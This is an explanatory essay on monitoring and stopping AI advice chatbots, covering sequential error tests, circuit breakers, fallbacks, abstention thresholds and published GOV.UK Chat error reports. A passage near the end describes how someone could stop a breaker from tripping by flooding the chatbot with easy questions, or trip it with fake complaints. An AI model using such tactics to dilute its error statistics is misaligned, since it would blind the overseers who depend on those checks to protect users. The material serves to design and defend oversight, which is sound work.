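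Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring in medicine as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. Their proposal covers only predictive models. They exclude language models because they regard monitoring as unsolved even for the simpler systems. The main obstacle is that known correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Correct answers are easier to get for a benefits chatbot than for a risk score, since an expert can check the chatbot's answer against the rules the same day, without waiting to see what happens to a patient.

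### A sequential test on the example chatbot

A simple weekly count often misses the fault in the example chatbot. If the operator acts whenever staff find six or more serious errors among the 200 answers they review each week, it will catch the fault in only 56% of the weeks when the fault is present. For a single fixed-sample test with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, staff would have to review nearly 600 answers, which would take three weeks.

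The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, usually needs fewer answers than a fixed-size sample because staff can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It keeps a running score, starting at zero, that compares a serious error rate of 3% with one of 1%. A seriously wrong answer is three times as likely under the higher rate, so it adds ln 3, or 1.099. Any other answer is slightly less likely under the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204. It therefore takes about 54 other answers to cancel one serious error.

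The two error probabilities set the score's limits. With a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a fault, the test signals a fault when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.50, and gives an all-clear when it falls to ln(0.10/0.99), or −2.29. Staff keep reviewing answers while the score is between these limits. Five serious errors within the first 53 answers are enough to signal a fault, and 113 answers without a serious error are enough for an all-clear.

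The length of the test depends on how much the score changes per answer. At an error rate of 3%, it rises by an average of 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204, or about 0.0132. The test ends at 4.50 nine times out of ten and otherwise at −2.29, so the average final score is 3.82. Dividing 3.82 by 0.0132 gives about 290 reviewed answers. At 200 a week, that takes nearly a week and a half, during which about 435 serious errors go out. About 145 of these would have gone out even without the fault. The true average is slightly higher, roughly 320 answers, because the last error usually carries the score past the limit and the formula ignores the excess.

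Checking more answers each week shortens the wait proportionally. If staff checked 1,000 a week, they would reach 290 in two days, after about 87 serious errors. But at five minutes an answer, that would take 83 hours of work a week instead of 17.

The test also depends on reviewers recognising serious errors. With these settings, the score rises on average only if they mark more than 1.8% of answers as seriously wrong. If they miss a third of the errors, perhaps because most are omissions, they will mark only 2% of answers in a week with the fault, and the score will barely rise. The operator should base both rates on what its own reviewers find.

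Wald's test assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout a run, but a fault usually begins at an unknown time. If the operator let the score run on instead of ending the test at an all-clear, ten normal weeks would push it down to about −18. If the fault then began, the score would take almost nine weeks to climb to the limit, because the chatbot's earlier good record would offset the new evidence.

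A cumulative-sum chart uses the same additions and subtractions but never lets the score fall below zero, so old successes can't build up credit. With the limit still at 4.50, a fault that begins while the score is at zero produces a signal after about 300 reviewed answers on average, whenever it begins. The chart would give a false alarm roughly once every 16 months, which matters more if a signal stops the chatbot automatically.

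Checking each subject separately can reveal a problem faster than any of these tests. If all 200 extra errors are in answers to the week's 800 savings questions, about a quarter of those answers are seriously wrong. A random sample of 200 answers would include only about 16 on savings, but about four of those would be wrong, and a reviewer who sorts the sample by subject would probably notice.

### GOV.UK Chat

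Operators seldom publish the figures such tests need, but the British government has published some for GOV.UK Chat. In the web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In a later four-week pilot, 641 users of the government's app asked 2,670. The Government Digital Service, which builds the chatbot, reported that accuracy rose from 76% on its earliest benchmark to 90%. It opened the chatbot to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially in mid-May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. Hargrove (2026) reported for the service in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* that performance matched that of the recent pilot.

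Dan Neidle, who founded the think tank Tax Policy Associates, found errors almost at once. He asked whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot's answer was that he would stay eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. The limit is £100,000. A rise to exactly £100,000 may not exceed it, but a parent who believed this reason and accepted a slightly larger rise could lose the support. Neidle also asked about selling two MacBooks for £1,300, and the answer mentioned capital gains tax, which he said does not apply to a MacBook. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, said that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was much more accurate than the human alternative.

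The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which campaigns for people who cannot afford tax advice, tested common tax questions the same month. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports mixed results. The chatbot gave a full and useful answer on whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. It said that no capital gains tax would arise on giving a house to a sister, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. This error is serious because someone who relied on the answer could fail to pay tax she owes. The chatbot also told a person with a pension of £33,000 that he would not have to repay his winter fuel payment, although that depends on his total taxable income.

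A few wrong answers to chosen questions don't disprove the 90% accuracy figure, which already implies that one answer in ten is inaccurate. The group's tests suggested lower reliability on tax, but they were limited too. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content, and the inaccurate ones often answer part of the question, so many of the failures may be harmless. But the figure doesn't separate the harmless failures from the serious ones. If it held during the quiet launch, as many as 1,500 of the 15,000 questions received an inaccurate answer, and nobody outside the government can tell how many of those answers could have cost somebody money.

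The 90% accuracy figure is also an average across all topics. Demand is strongest for tax, driving and benefits, so lower accuracy on tax would affect a large share of users. The figure counts only questions the chatbot answers, and it answers 88% of those within its scope. If both figures apply to the same questions, about 79 in 100 get an accurate answer. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since the margin of error is under two percentage points if the 90% is based on the 1,338 answers that staff reviewed in the app pilot.

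None of the government's published documents on testing and operating the chatbot gives an error rate at which the chatbot would be stopped. Its entry in the official register of algorithmic tools, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT* (the initials of the parent department), describes the testing methods and lists inaccurate responses as a risk, to be addressed by further testing, warnings and links to sources. The entry dates from October 2025 and still describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister's reply in March 2026 to a member of the House of Lords who had asked how the government assessed accuracy. The minister referred to user testing, independent evaluation and safeguards, but gave no error limit.

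The Government Digital Service's *Turning GOV.UK Chat off*, last updated in February 2026, explains which permissions staff need, which setting to change, and that they must leave a comment recording the reason. It does not explain when to turn the service off. Automated monitoring also flags possible safety and quality problems for human review "in a timely manner". The public description therefore identifies what is monitored and the response, but gives no threshold or deadline. The documentation for the monitoring software is private, so a fuller rule may exist internally.

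The Government Digital Service says it cannot make one-off fixes for particular queries, because every improvement must work across hundreds of thousands of pages. This is sensible, since a narrow fix can easily fail when a question is reworded. But the childcare error Neidle reported may then remain until a general improvement is made, unless some rule requires a temporary block on the topic. The service keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so staff can look up exactly what he received.

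### The hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a hospital acted on indirect evidence of a problem with a statistical model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It shut the model down after the number of alerts more than doubled from its pre-pandemic level, according to a brief account in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024). ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* describes the shutdown as temporary, which would make it a suspension.

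The volume of alerts, which had doubled, was itself a reason to act. Staff had to respond to all of them in the middle of an emergency, and nobody could wait for reviewers to establish the correct diagnosis in several hundred cases. The increase does not prove that the model had become less accurate, because COVID-19 can make people severely ill and some of the extra alerts may have been right.

The 2024 paper tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on records from two other hospitals, both in Germany, and found no surge in alerts during the pandemic. Several of its authors work for Dedalus, which supplies hospital software, and the test used past records rather than a live service.

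Its results show that whether a trigger fires can depend on which measure the operator monitors. The models ranked patients by risk about equally well from year to year, but their probabilities for sepsis and delirium drifted, so that a stated risk no longer matched the share of patients who fell ill. Only a trigger based on the probabilities, not one based on ranking, would have fired. According to the paper's analysis of clinical decisions, the drift did not affect how useful the models were, so the trigger would have correctly detected a change of little practical importance.

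### When successful treatment makes a predictor look worse

A risk score can also appear to fail because doctors act on it. Suppose a hospital model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without treatment, 300 of the flagged patients and 100 of the others would deteriorate. So 30% of the model's alerts are correct, and it flags 75% of the patients who would deteriorate.

Now doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 200 of the 300 cases. The model gives the same scores as before, but only 100 flagged patients deteriorate, so according to the records it was right about 10% of its alerts and caught half of the patients who got worse. A rate trigger based on these records would switch the model off while it was helping to protect 200 people. Once it was off, untreated patients would deteriorate again, and its predictions would look accurate.

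Retraining on such records makes the problem real. The new model learns that patients with these symptoms usually do well, because the records don't separate low risk from successful treatment. ACP Internist reports a simulation that used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, its ability to leave low-risk patients unflagged, after one retraining. When a kidney-injury model was already in use, a new model for deaths lost 8% to 15%. These losses were simulated, but the mechanism requires only that doctors respond to predictions and that records omit the reason for their actions.

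The researchers recommend recording when and how predictions influence treatment. An operator could then compare flagged patients who got early treatment with similar flagged patients who didn't, though the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show. A chatbot that explains benefits rules largely avoids the problem, since reviewers can check its answers against the rules without knowing what happened to the user. The problem returns if the operator judges the chatbot by outcomes, such as how many users later lose a claim.

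### Monitoring a model that does many jobs

Much of the theory of monitoring comes from models built for one task, which are trained on one group of patients and get worse as the patients change. Kellogg and colleagues argue that this expectation doesn't apply to language models, because they were trained on a vast general collection of text and never had a particular clinic's patients as their baseline. Their performance can still vary with the instructions they are given, new medical knowledge or a supplier's update that the hospital may not know about.

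Before concluding that a language model has changed over time, a tester needs to know how often its answers vary within a single day. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, given the same radiology exam questions several months later, chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. They treat this as a sign of drift, but some of those differences might also have appeared between two runs on the same day.

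Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring each capability, such as summarising or translating, across all the tasks that use it. They imagine a hospital where one language model summarises hospital stays, drafts notes from consultations and writes discharge instructions. Reviewers find omissions in each type of document too rarely to see a pattern. When they look at all the cases together, they see that the model leaves things out when the input exceeds a certain length, so the hospital can shorten the input for all three tasks.

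This could make the sequential test faster. Suppose three chatbots use the same model, each has the error rates of the example chatbot, and staff review 100 answers a week from each. If a shared fault raises the error rate of all three to 3%, staff would need almost three weeks to review the 290 answers from one chatbot, but only one week to review that many from all three combined. If the fault affects only one chatbot, the combined error rate is 1.7%, which is below the 1.8% at which the score begins to rise. The combined test would then probably give an all-clear while one chatbot was making three times its usual number of serious errors. An operator therefore needs to run both the combined test and the separate ones, although each additional test brings more false alarms.

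The hospital in the proposal is imaginary, and the paper reports no trial of the method. It says high-risk uses will probably still need task-by-task monitoring and human oversight. It also leaves the thresholds for action to be worked out through experience, with help from statistical quality control, the field that produced the cumulative-sum chart.

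## Circuit breakers that stop a system automatically

A circuit breaker automatically stops or restricts a system when a trigger fires, and tests the system before full service returns. Without one, a trigger has no effect until somebody carries out the response, and at night there may be nobody to do it. Engineers have long used breakers to protect programs from other software that has stopped responding. Breakers are harder to use on systems that give advice, because a computer can recognise a missing reply much more easily than a wrong one.

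The name comes from household wiring. When electricity was new, people plugged too many appliances into one circuit, and the wires sometimes got hot enough to start a fire (*Circuit Breaker*, O'Reilly, an extract from Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*). An electrical breaker cuts the current before that happens. In his own *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) credits Nygard's book with popularising the software version.

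The term "circuit breaker" has two unrelated meanings. A stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set percentage. Prices are public, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was right. AI researchers also use the term for a training technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. That technique changes the model itself and would not stop it from giving an outdated savings limit for a benefit.

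### One full cycle

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it depends on. Its states are named as in an electrical circuit, so "closed" means that requests flow and "open" means that they don't.

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from applications to language models. It has a circuit breaker around Redis, a fast data store it consults when checking access. Without the breaker, a slow Redis could make 100 copies of the gateway wait 30 seconds each and then query the main database at once. The database would receive 100 times its normal load, and the whole gateway could fail.

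While the breaker is closed, it counts consecutive failures. After five, it opens, and for the next 60 seconds the gateway does not try Redis, so each call fails immediately instead of waiting. The breaker then becomes half-open and lets one trial request through. If Redis replies, the breaker closes and normal service resumes; otherwise it opens for another 60 seconds.

Engineers vary all of these numbers. Fowler suggests tripping the breaker at a 50% failure rate, or after ten timeouts or three failed connections. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, the breaker closes only after several trial requests in a row succeed. The default wait in Microsoft's current programming library is only five seconds. Nygard points out in *Failure Comes in Flavors* that faults of this kind tend to last for minutes or hours. An immediate retry will therefore probably fail, but a later one may succeed.

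### Why a wrong answer doesn't trip an ordinary breaker

A failed call produces an error code or no reply. When the example chatbot gives the old savings limit, the reply arrives on time and in the right format, so an ordinary breaker counts it as a success. In Fowler's simplest version, that success would reset the failure count to zero.

*SPL* (2026) describes a language for programming tasks that use language models. The language's list of errors includes "hallucination detected", input that is too long, and a budget that has run out. The software raises the last two automatically when the program reaches a limit. It can't yet detect a hallucination, so the programmer has to add a check, such as a second model that judges the answer.

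A circuit breaker for AI advice depends on staff, a grading model or both to check separately whether answers are correct. This check takes time, often covers only a sample of answers and is sometimes wrong. It usually happens after the user has read the answer, so the breaker can protect only later users.

An advice breaker also has to count errors among a fixed number of reviewed answers, with a limit not far above the usual count. When 3% of answers are seriously wrong, a limit of five consecutive failures would practically never trip the breaker, because the chance that any given five in a row are all seriously wrong is about one in 41 million. A limit of a 50% failure rate would practically never trip it either.

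The limit should apply only to serious errors. The Government Digital Service reports 90% accuracy for GOV.UK Chat. At that rate, reviewers of 200 answers would find about 20 inaccurate ones, and a limit of six inaccurate answers would stop the system almost every week.

An operator can also check each answer before anyone sees it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a robot whose plans come from GPT-4. A separate program rejects any plan that breaks the rules, so the robot carries out only valid plans. A benefits operator could similarly compare every savings limit in an answer with a table of current limits. But a filter blocks only the violations that its designers' model can predict. The table would not reveal a missing exception for pensioners, for example, and the circuit breaker is there for errors like this that get past the filter.

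### Breakers in deployed systems

Slack, the workplace messaging company, runs an automatic breaker across the language models behind its AI features. It trips when a model is slow to start replying, returns too many server errors or exceeds a limit on response time, none of which shows whether the model's answers are right. Slack then sends most requests to another model and a few to the affected one, which gets more as it recovers.

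Slack also lists falling customer feedback among the reasons to switch a feature to a backup model. This trigger is closer to what an advice system needs, but users often don't notice wrong advice. And if the wrong advice came from an outdated page, the backup model would repeat it.

GOV.UK Chat has several parts of a circuit breaker. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the service's entry in the official register, a second model checks each answer's language, tone and quality and looks for advice the chatbot shouldn't give. Users receive only answers that pass. The published documents describe no automatic link between the service's live monitoring and its off switch. However, the monitoring software, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, is private and might contain one.

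No published account appears to describe a public advice system that stops automatically because its answers are wrong. The case for such a system therefore rests on arithmetic and experience with other software.

### False trips on the example chatbot

Suppose the example chatbot's breaker trips when staff find six or more serious errors among the week's 200 reviewed answers. A chatbot working as usual has a 1.6% chance of reaching that number in any week, so it would trip the breaker about once every 62 weeks. Each of these stops would be a false trip, meaning one caused by chance or a faulty measurement while the system was working as well as usual.

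This count catches the fault in only 56% of weeks, so the fault would last nearly two weeks on average before the breaker tripped, and about 540 serious errors would reach users. If one such fault began each year, nearly half of all trips would be false alarms.

A lower limit would catch the fault sooner but cause more false trips. With a limit of five errors, the breaker would trip in 72% of weeks with the fault and in 5% of normal weeks. To improve both figures, the operator needs more evidence or a better way of combining it over time, such as the cumulative-sum chart.

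These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If they overlook a third of the serious errors, the breaker will catch the fault in only 21% of weeks. If they find every serious error but also mark 1% of sound answers as seriously wrong, they will mark about four answers in a normal week, and the breaker will trip falsely in about one normal week in five.

When a grading model checks all 10,000 answers, chance has little effect on the result. A limit of 670 flagged answers would almost perfectly separate a normal week, with about 585 flags, from a week with the fault, with about 755. But if an update to the grader raised its share of wrong flags from 5% to 7%, it would flag about 783 answers in a normal week and trip the breaker even though the chatbot had not changed. An operator could have staff read a sample of the flagged answers before the breaker acts.

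Microsoft mentions circuit breakers that adjust their limits based on past failure rates. This is risky for systems that give advice, because a slow rise in errors could also raise the limit.

### One breaker or one per topic

Nygard recommends dividing software into compartments, as watertight bulkheads divide a ship, so that a failure in one doesn't bring down the rest. A chatbot with a separate breaker for each topic could stop answering questions about savings while still answering questions about housing. Microsoft similarly notes that when one breaker covers several parts of a database, a fault in one part can block access to the others.

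However, each added breaker increases the chance of a false trip. Suppose the operator divides the chatbot's questions into 50 topics and gives each topic a breaker that trips at six serious errors among 200 reviewed answers. The breakers would average 0.8 false trips in a normal week, or about 42 a year, and staff would have to review 10,000 answers a week, which is every answer the chatbot gives. An operator with enough staff to do that could have them approve each answer before the user sees it, and would have little need for a breaker.

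Fewer topics and a lower limit work much better against a fault concentrated in one topic. Suppose there are 12 topics of about 800 questions each. Staff review 16 answers on each topic, 192 in all, and a topic's breaker trips at three serious errors. At least one of the 12 would trip falsely in only 0.6% of normal weeks. If all the extra errors concerned savings, the savings breaker would catch the fault in 83% of weeks, compared with 56% for the single breaker.

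If the extra errors were spread evenly over all 12 topics, though, at least one topic breaker would trip in only 13% of weeks, and it would block only its own topic. A change in one benefit rule tends to cause errors concentrated in one topic, while a new model can cause errors everywhere. The operator should therefore run the single breaker alongside the 12 topic breakers, using the same reviews. Together they would trip falsely about once a year.

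### Automatic stop or human confirmation

An automatic stop is useful because it is fast. If the breaker detects the fault at six on Friday evening but only sends an alert, and nobody looks at it until nine on Monday morning, about 75 more people will have received seriously wrong answers than in a normal weekend.

A person can, however, recognise some false trips. They can reread six answers in about half an hour and check whether the reviewers marked them correctly and whether the errors have anything in common. If four of the six concern savings, the system probably has a fault in how it handles that topic. Six unrelated errors could be chance, but they could also come from a fault that affects every topic, so the lack of a pattern isn't enough to dismiss the alert.

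The operator can combine the two with an automatic stop that takes effect after two hours unless somebody cancels it. At the example chatbot's rates, the delay allows two or three extra serious errors, but it gives staff time to reject a bad measurement. Whoever cancels a stop should have to record the reason.

The rule can also depend on how much of the service the breaker would shut off. Blocking one topic for a few hours has little effect on users, so the breaker can do it without confirmation, especially after a report of an answer that could kill someone. Ordinary breakers have a similar exception. Microsoft notes that they can trip immediately when a single failure contains enough information. Suspending the whole chatbot affects every user, so a short delay for human review is more worthwhile.

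Staff need manual control of the breaker. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends that administrators be able to force a breaker open or closed. Staff may need to open it if they learn of a new law before the error count rises, or close it if they discover that the grader is at fault.

### Trial requests and the return to service

A single trial request is good evidence that a data store is replying again but poor evidence that a chatbot is giving sound advice, because a faulty chatbot would still answer without a serious error 97% of the time. If staff required 99 answers in a row with no serious error, a faulty chatbot would pass only about 5% of the time, but a working one would pass only 37% of the time. The sequential test is less likely to fail a working chatbot, but staff must review about 240 answers on average to clear one, which takes 20 hours of staff time.

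In the original pattern, the trial requests come from real users, who at worst see an error message. In an advice system, a failed trial could give somebody wrong advice. The operator should use stored questions instead, or send copies of new questions to the chatbot without showing users the answers. Slack used such copies, known as shadow requests, to test capacity before it moved to a new host for its models.

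The case for restarting a chatbot automatically is strongest after a false trip, because the chatbot was working as usual and waiting for approval deprives users of sound answers. Automatic restart also suits a supplier's outage, which may end without any action by the operator. But a chatbot that gives an outdated savings limit will still give it when the timer runs out. After a trip caused by suspected wrong answers, a person should approve the restart once they know either what has changed in the system or why the trip was false.

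Service can return gradually. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), a tool that has failed gets its full share of work back only after several successful calls, so that a rush of requests does not overwhelm it. In an advice system, a gradual return limits how many people are exposed if the fault remains. If the example chatbot reopened to a tenth of its users, the fault would cause 30 serious errors a week instead of 300. The usual 200 reviews would then cover a fifth of all answers.

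### Repeated trips, false complaints and silent failures

*Distributed Application Architecture Patterns* warns that a badly tuned breaker can switch back and forth between stopping and trying again. Engineers usually respond by lengthening the wait after each failed attempt. But when a system gives advice, every premature return exposes more people to wrong answers, so the operator needs to ask why the breaker tripped again. The example chatbot has about a 6% chance of tripping the single breaker within four weeks of its return if it is working properly, and a 96% chance if the fault is still there. A second trip within that time is therefore strong evidence of a real fault, and the chatbot should stay off until somebody has found the cause.

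People could also trip a breaker deliberately. If ten complaints in a day suspended the chatbot, one person with ten accounts could shut it down. Campaigners could use the same method to remove accurate answers they dislike, such as America.gov's original answer about the 2020 election. A reviewer should therefore check each answer that draws a complaint, and only documented errors should count towards the limit. A report of a potentially fatal answer can't wait that long, but software can immediately check whether the reported exchange is in the operator's records. If it is, the breaker can block that topic while staff read the exchange.

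Someone could also stop a breaker from tripping by sending the chatbot easy questions. Adding 10,000 of them during a week with the fault would lower the share of serious errors from 3% to about 1.5%. The single breaker would then catch the fault in 8% of weeks instead of 56%, although just as many real users would receive wrong advice. The operator's own automated tests could have the same effect, so staff should exclude them from the sample.

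A breaker can fail without anyone noticing. If the reviewers are on leave or the grader has crashed, the error count stays at zero, just as it would if every answer were perfect. The breaker should also count completed reviews and alert staff when there are too few. Even when all 200 reviews are done, a long run of zeros is suspicious. The chance of finding no serious errors is 13% in a normal week, but only 0.24% for three normal weeks in a row. The reviewers have probably missed something, unless the chatbot has improved.

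Staff should also get an alert whenever the breaker opens, which the usual technical alarms may not provide. As of 2024, the Government Digital Service had configured GOV.UK Chat's most urgent alert to ignore the "service unavailable" code, because the chatbot returns that code when staff have switched it off deliberately. This prevents needless calls to engineers, but if a breaker used the same code, nobody would get that alert.

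Alerts must also reach someone who can fix the problem. An engineer on night duty can restart a server but may not know the current savings limit for a benefit. The conversational assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) records why it falls back to a more cautious reply each time. It separates technical failures, such as a timeout, from cases where its rules allow no suitable action, because different teams have to fix them.

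### Drills

A drill tests every step from the first error to the shutdown. Staff can add six answers known to be seriously wrong to the week's review queue, without showing them to users. The reviewers should mark all six, the count should reach the limit, and the breaker should stop a test copy of the chatbot. If the reviewers mark only four, they have missed a third of the planted errors, although six is too small a sample to measure their usual miss rate precisely. Staff then remove the planted answers from the count.

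The off switch needs its own test. The Government Digital Service suggests switching off one of GOV.UK Chat's interfaces in a development copy and checking that requests return the "service unavailable" code. The chatbot's two interfaces have separate switches, so turning off only the web version would leave it running for the public, who use the app. Staff who lack the necessary permissions and can't grant them to themselves have to find a developer who can, and a drill on a Sunday would show how long that takes.

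Nygard points out that the strangest failures never occur in testing unless engineers cause them. He recommends replacing the remote service with a program designed to malfunction, for example by accepting requests and returning random data. For an advice system, the equivalent is a test chatbot that gives prompt, polite replies but presents last year's savings limit as the current one.

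## What users get when the system may not answer

A fallback is what designers have planned in advance for users to get when the system may not answer. Without one, staff have to improvise, and Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that such decisions may go unrecorded. If a breaker blocks every savings question on Friday evening, it stops the wrong answers, but without a fallback, a man whose aunt left him 8,000 still doesn't know whether his benefit payments will stop.

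### Six forms of fallback

| Fallback | What must exist beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | A message for each kind of stop, with a next step | The user still has no answer |
| Link to the official page | A list that matches topics to pages, and somebody who keeps it current | The user has to find and apply the rule alone |
| Fixed answer | A text that an expert has checked, with a date for the next check | It ignores the user's circumstances |
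| Earlier version of the chatbot | A copy that still runs and that staff have tested against current rules | It has any fault that is older than the copy |
| Rule-based tool | A calculator or questionnaire that somebody maintains | It covers only the cases its authors foresaw |
| Human adviser | Trained staff with free hours and access to the user's exchange | Queues and human error |

A refusal should include a reason so that the user can decide what to do next. If the chatbot will not discuss savings until Friday, the user can wait or phone, and if it needs her age, she can supply it. A user who sees only "I can't help with that" will probably reword the question, which may get her past the block and back to the wrong answer.

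A link can be a better fallback than it looks. In the Oxford study of medical advice, people who used their normal sources chose the right action about as often as people who used a language model, though neither group did well. A link would help users of the example chatbot, because the live page has the new savings limit and only the chatbot's copy is out of date. It would not have helped with America.gov's answer on hepatitis B, because the official fact sheets were also out of date. Staff should choose the link for each topic by hand, since a faulty search could pick the wrong page.

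Fixed answers suit emergencies and questions that many people ask in the same form. Within minutes, an expert could check a short text on the savings limit, the higher limit for pensioners and the discretion in hardship cases. A questionnaire could ask for the user's age and savings and apply the relevant limit. Staff can test every path through it before they need it.

A human adviser can ask for details the user left out, but may also give wrong answers, as staff at Canada's tax call centre usually did. An operator should test its advisers with the same questions as its chatbot before treating the advisers as the safe option.

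### One answer or the whole service

When the system withholds one answer, the software can still identify the topic, show the matching fixed answer and pass the conversation to an adviser. In a suspension, all of those functions may be off, so the fallback has to work without the chatbot and serve every user at once.

Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well, had a fallback for each situation. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send the user a prompt, based partly on data from an electric toothbrush. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes the app's clinical trial, in which 79 people took part for 70 days each.

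Every morning the algorithm made a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, and the app saved it on the participant's phone. If the app could not get a new schedule, it followed the saved one. If the algorithm was running but lacked the data for a personalized decision, it chose between a prompt and no prompt with equal probability. To protect future decisions, the algorithm stored faulty data but did not learn from it.

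The trial needed all three rules. The algorithm crashed twice, and participants got prompts from their saved schedules until the developers restarted it. It lost its database connection three times and issued random schedules when this happened. On two other occasions, it excluded missing or malformed data from its learning.

These safeguards missed one fault. The server did not wait long enough to collect everybody's schedule, so it sent some participants a blank one. The algorithm was working properly, so no fallback started. Staff noticed that only a few people had prompts, and the team fixed the problem the next business day.

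Random choice was acceptable in Oralytics because an unnecessary prompt to brush does little harm, but a benefits chatbot could not pick a savings limit at random. An advice operator could still copy the saved schedule by storing emergency numbers and fixed answers on users' phones, so they would be available if the server failed.

MiWaves, a similar trial aimed at reducing cannabis use among 122 young adults, shows why the fallback needs its own machine. If the algorithm failed, the server was supposed to make the random choice instead. But both ran on the same machine, and when it ran short of memory, the server malfunctioned too.

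### Choosing when to abstain

A system abstains when it withholds an answer because a score suggests the answer is too likely to be wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing the harm of an error against the harm of rejecting a case.

Suppose a referral to an adviser costs a user £5 in lost time and a wrong answer costs her £500 (both figures are invented). If the probability of a wrong answer is *p*, answering costs her an average of *p* × £500, so the system should refer her whenever *p* is above 5/500, or 1%. If a wrong answer would cost only £50, the threshold rises to 10%. An operator should set the threshold separately for each topic, because mistakes cost far more on some topics than on others.

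*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the score used to decide whether to answer is reliable, a stricter threshold lowers both. The risks of two systems can be compared fairly only at the same coverage, since a system can look accurate by answering only easy questions.

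Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested two measures of a language model's confidence in its answers. In 2024, they gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. One measure was the confidence, from 0 to 100, that each model stated when asked. The other was the token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

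The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Typical values ranged from 90 to 100 across the nine models and stayed high when the answers were wrong. Token probability was a better guide. With GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 87% of the time, compared with 70% for stated confidence.

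The study's percentages for GPT-4o work out as follows for every 1,000 questions.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, so the user gets the answer | 703 | 14 | 717 |
| Below the threshold, so the system withholds it | 187 | 96 | 283 |
| All questions | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

When the system could decline to answer, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 11% to 2%, but it answered only 72% of questions. For every wrong answer it withheld, it also withheld about two right ones. Weaker models improved less. With GPT-3.5, 37% of the wrong answers still passed the threshold for answering.

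These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, apparently on the same questions they used to report its performance. The questions were also multiple choice, so the probability of one letter covered the whole answer. No single probability covers the limit, the exception and the deadline in the paragraphs a benefits chatbot writes. The models are also old, and newer ones may produce different results.

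A threshold also works only if the confidence score matches the real error rate. If answers scored at 99% are wrong one time in 20, a threshold meant to limit errors to 1% will let through five times that many. Bentegeac and colleagues found that every model tended to be overconfident, although larger models were less so.

Some questions have no right answer until the user supplies another fact, such as their age. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that a confidence threshold could not separate these from questions that the model got wrong. A threshold strict enough to reject the unanswerable questions also withheld most of the good answers. The paper proposes a separate score for whether the question is answerable. An advice system could use this distinction to decide when to ask the user for a missing fact and when to refer a question to an adviser because it is too hard for the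 system.

### Why a confident wrong answer passes

A confidence score shows how strongly a model favours one answer over the others. If the error comes from the documents or the training data, a wrong answer may score as high as a right one would. The example chatbot with the old savings page will give the old limit with a high score, so a confidence threshold will not block that answer.

Another common score is agreement. The system asks the model the same question several times and answers only if the replies match. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a medical system that collects eight answers to each question and looks for more evidence if they differ. On questions from the same US exam, all eight answers matched on the first round 59% of the time, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers were wrong. The operator cannot screen out these errors by requiring more agreement,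 because all eight answers already match. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The researchers then had the system search for evidence against each unanimous answer and ask the model again. This challenge changed the majority answer more often when it had been wrong (14% to 27% of cases, depending on the set of questions) than when it had been right (3% to 6%), but most of the wrong answers did not change. When the researchers also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous exam questions with an error rate of 9%, down from 13%. The challenge typically added nearly two minutes per question.

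The tests used small models and multiple-choice questions, so the rates may not apply to a current chatbot, but the weakness doesn't depend on the model's size. Searching for contrary evidence would show that the savings limit was out of date only if the system could find a page with the new limit.

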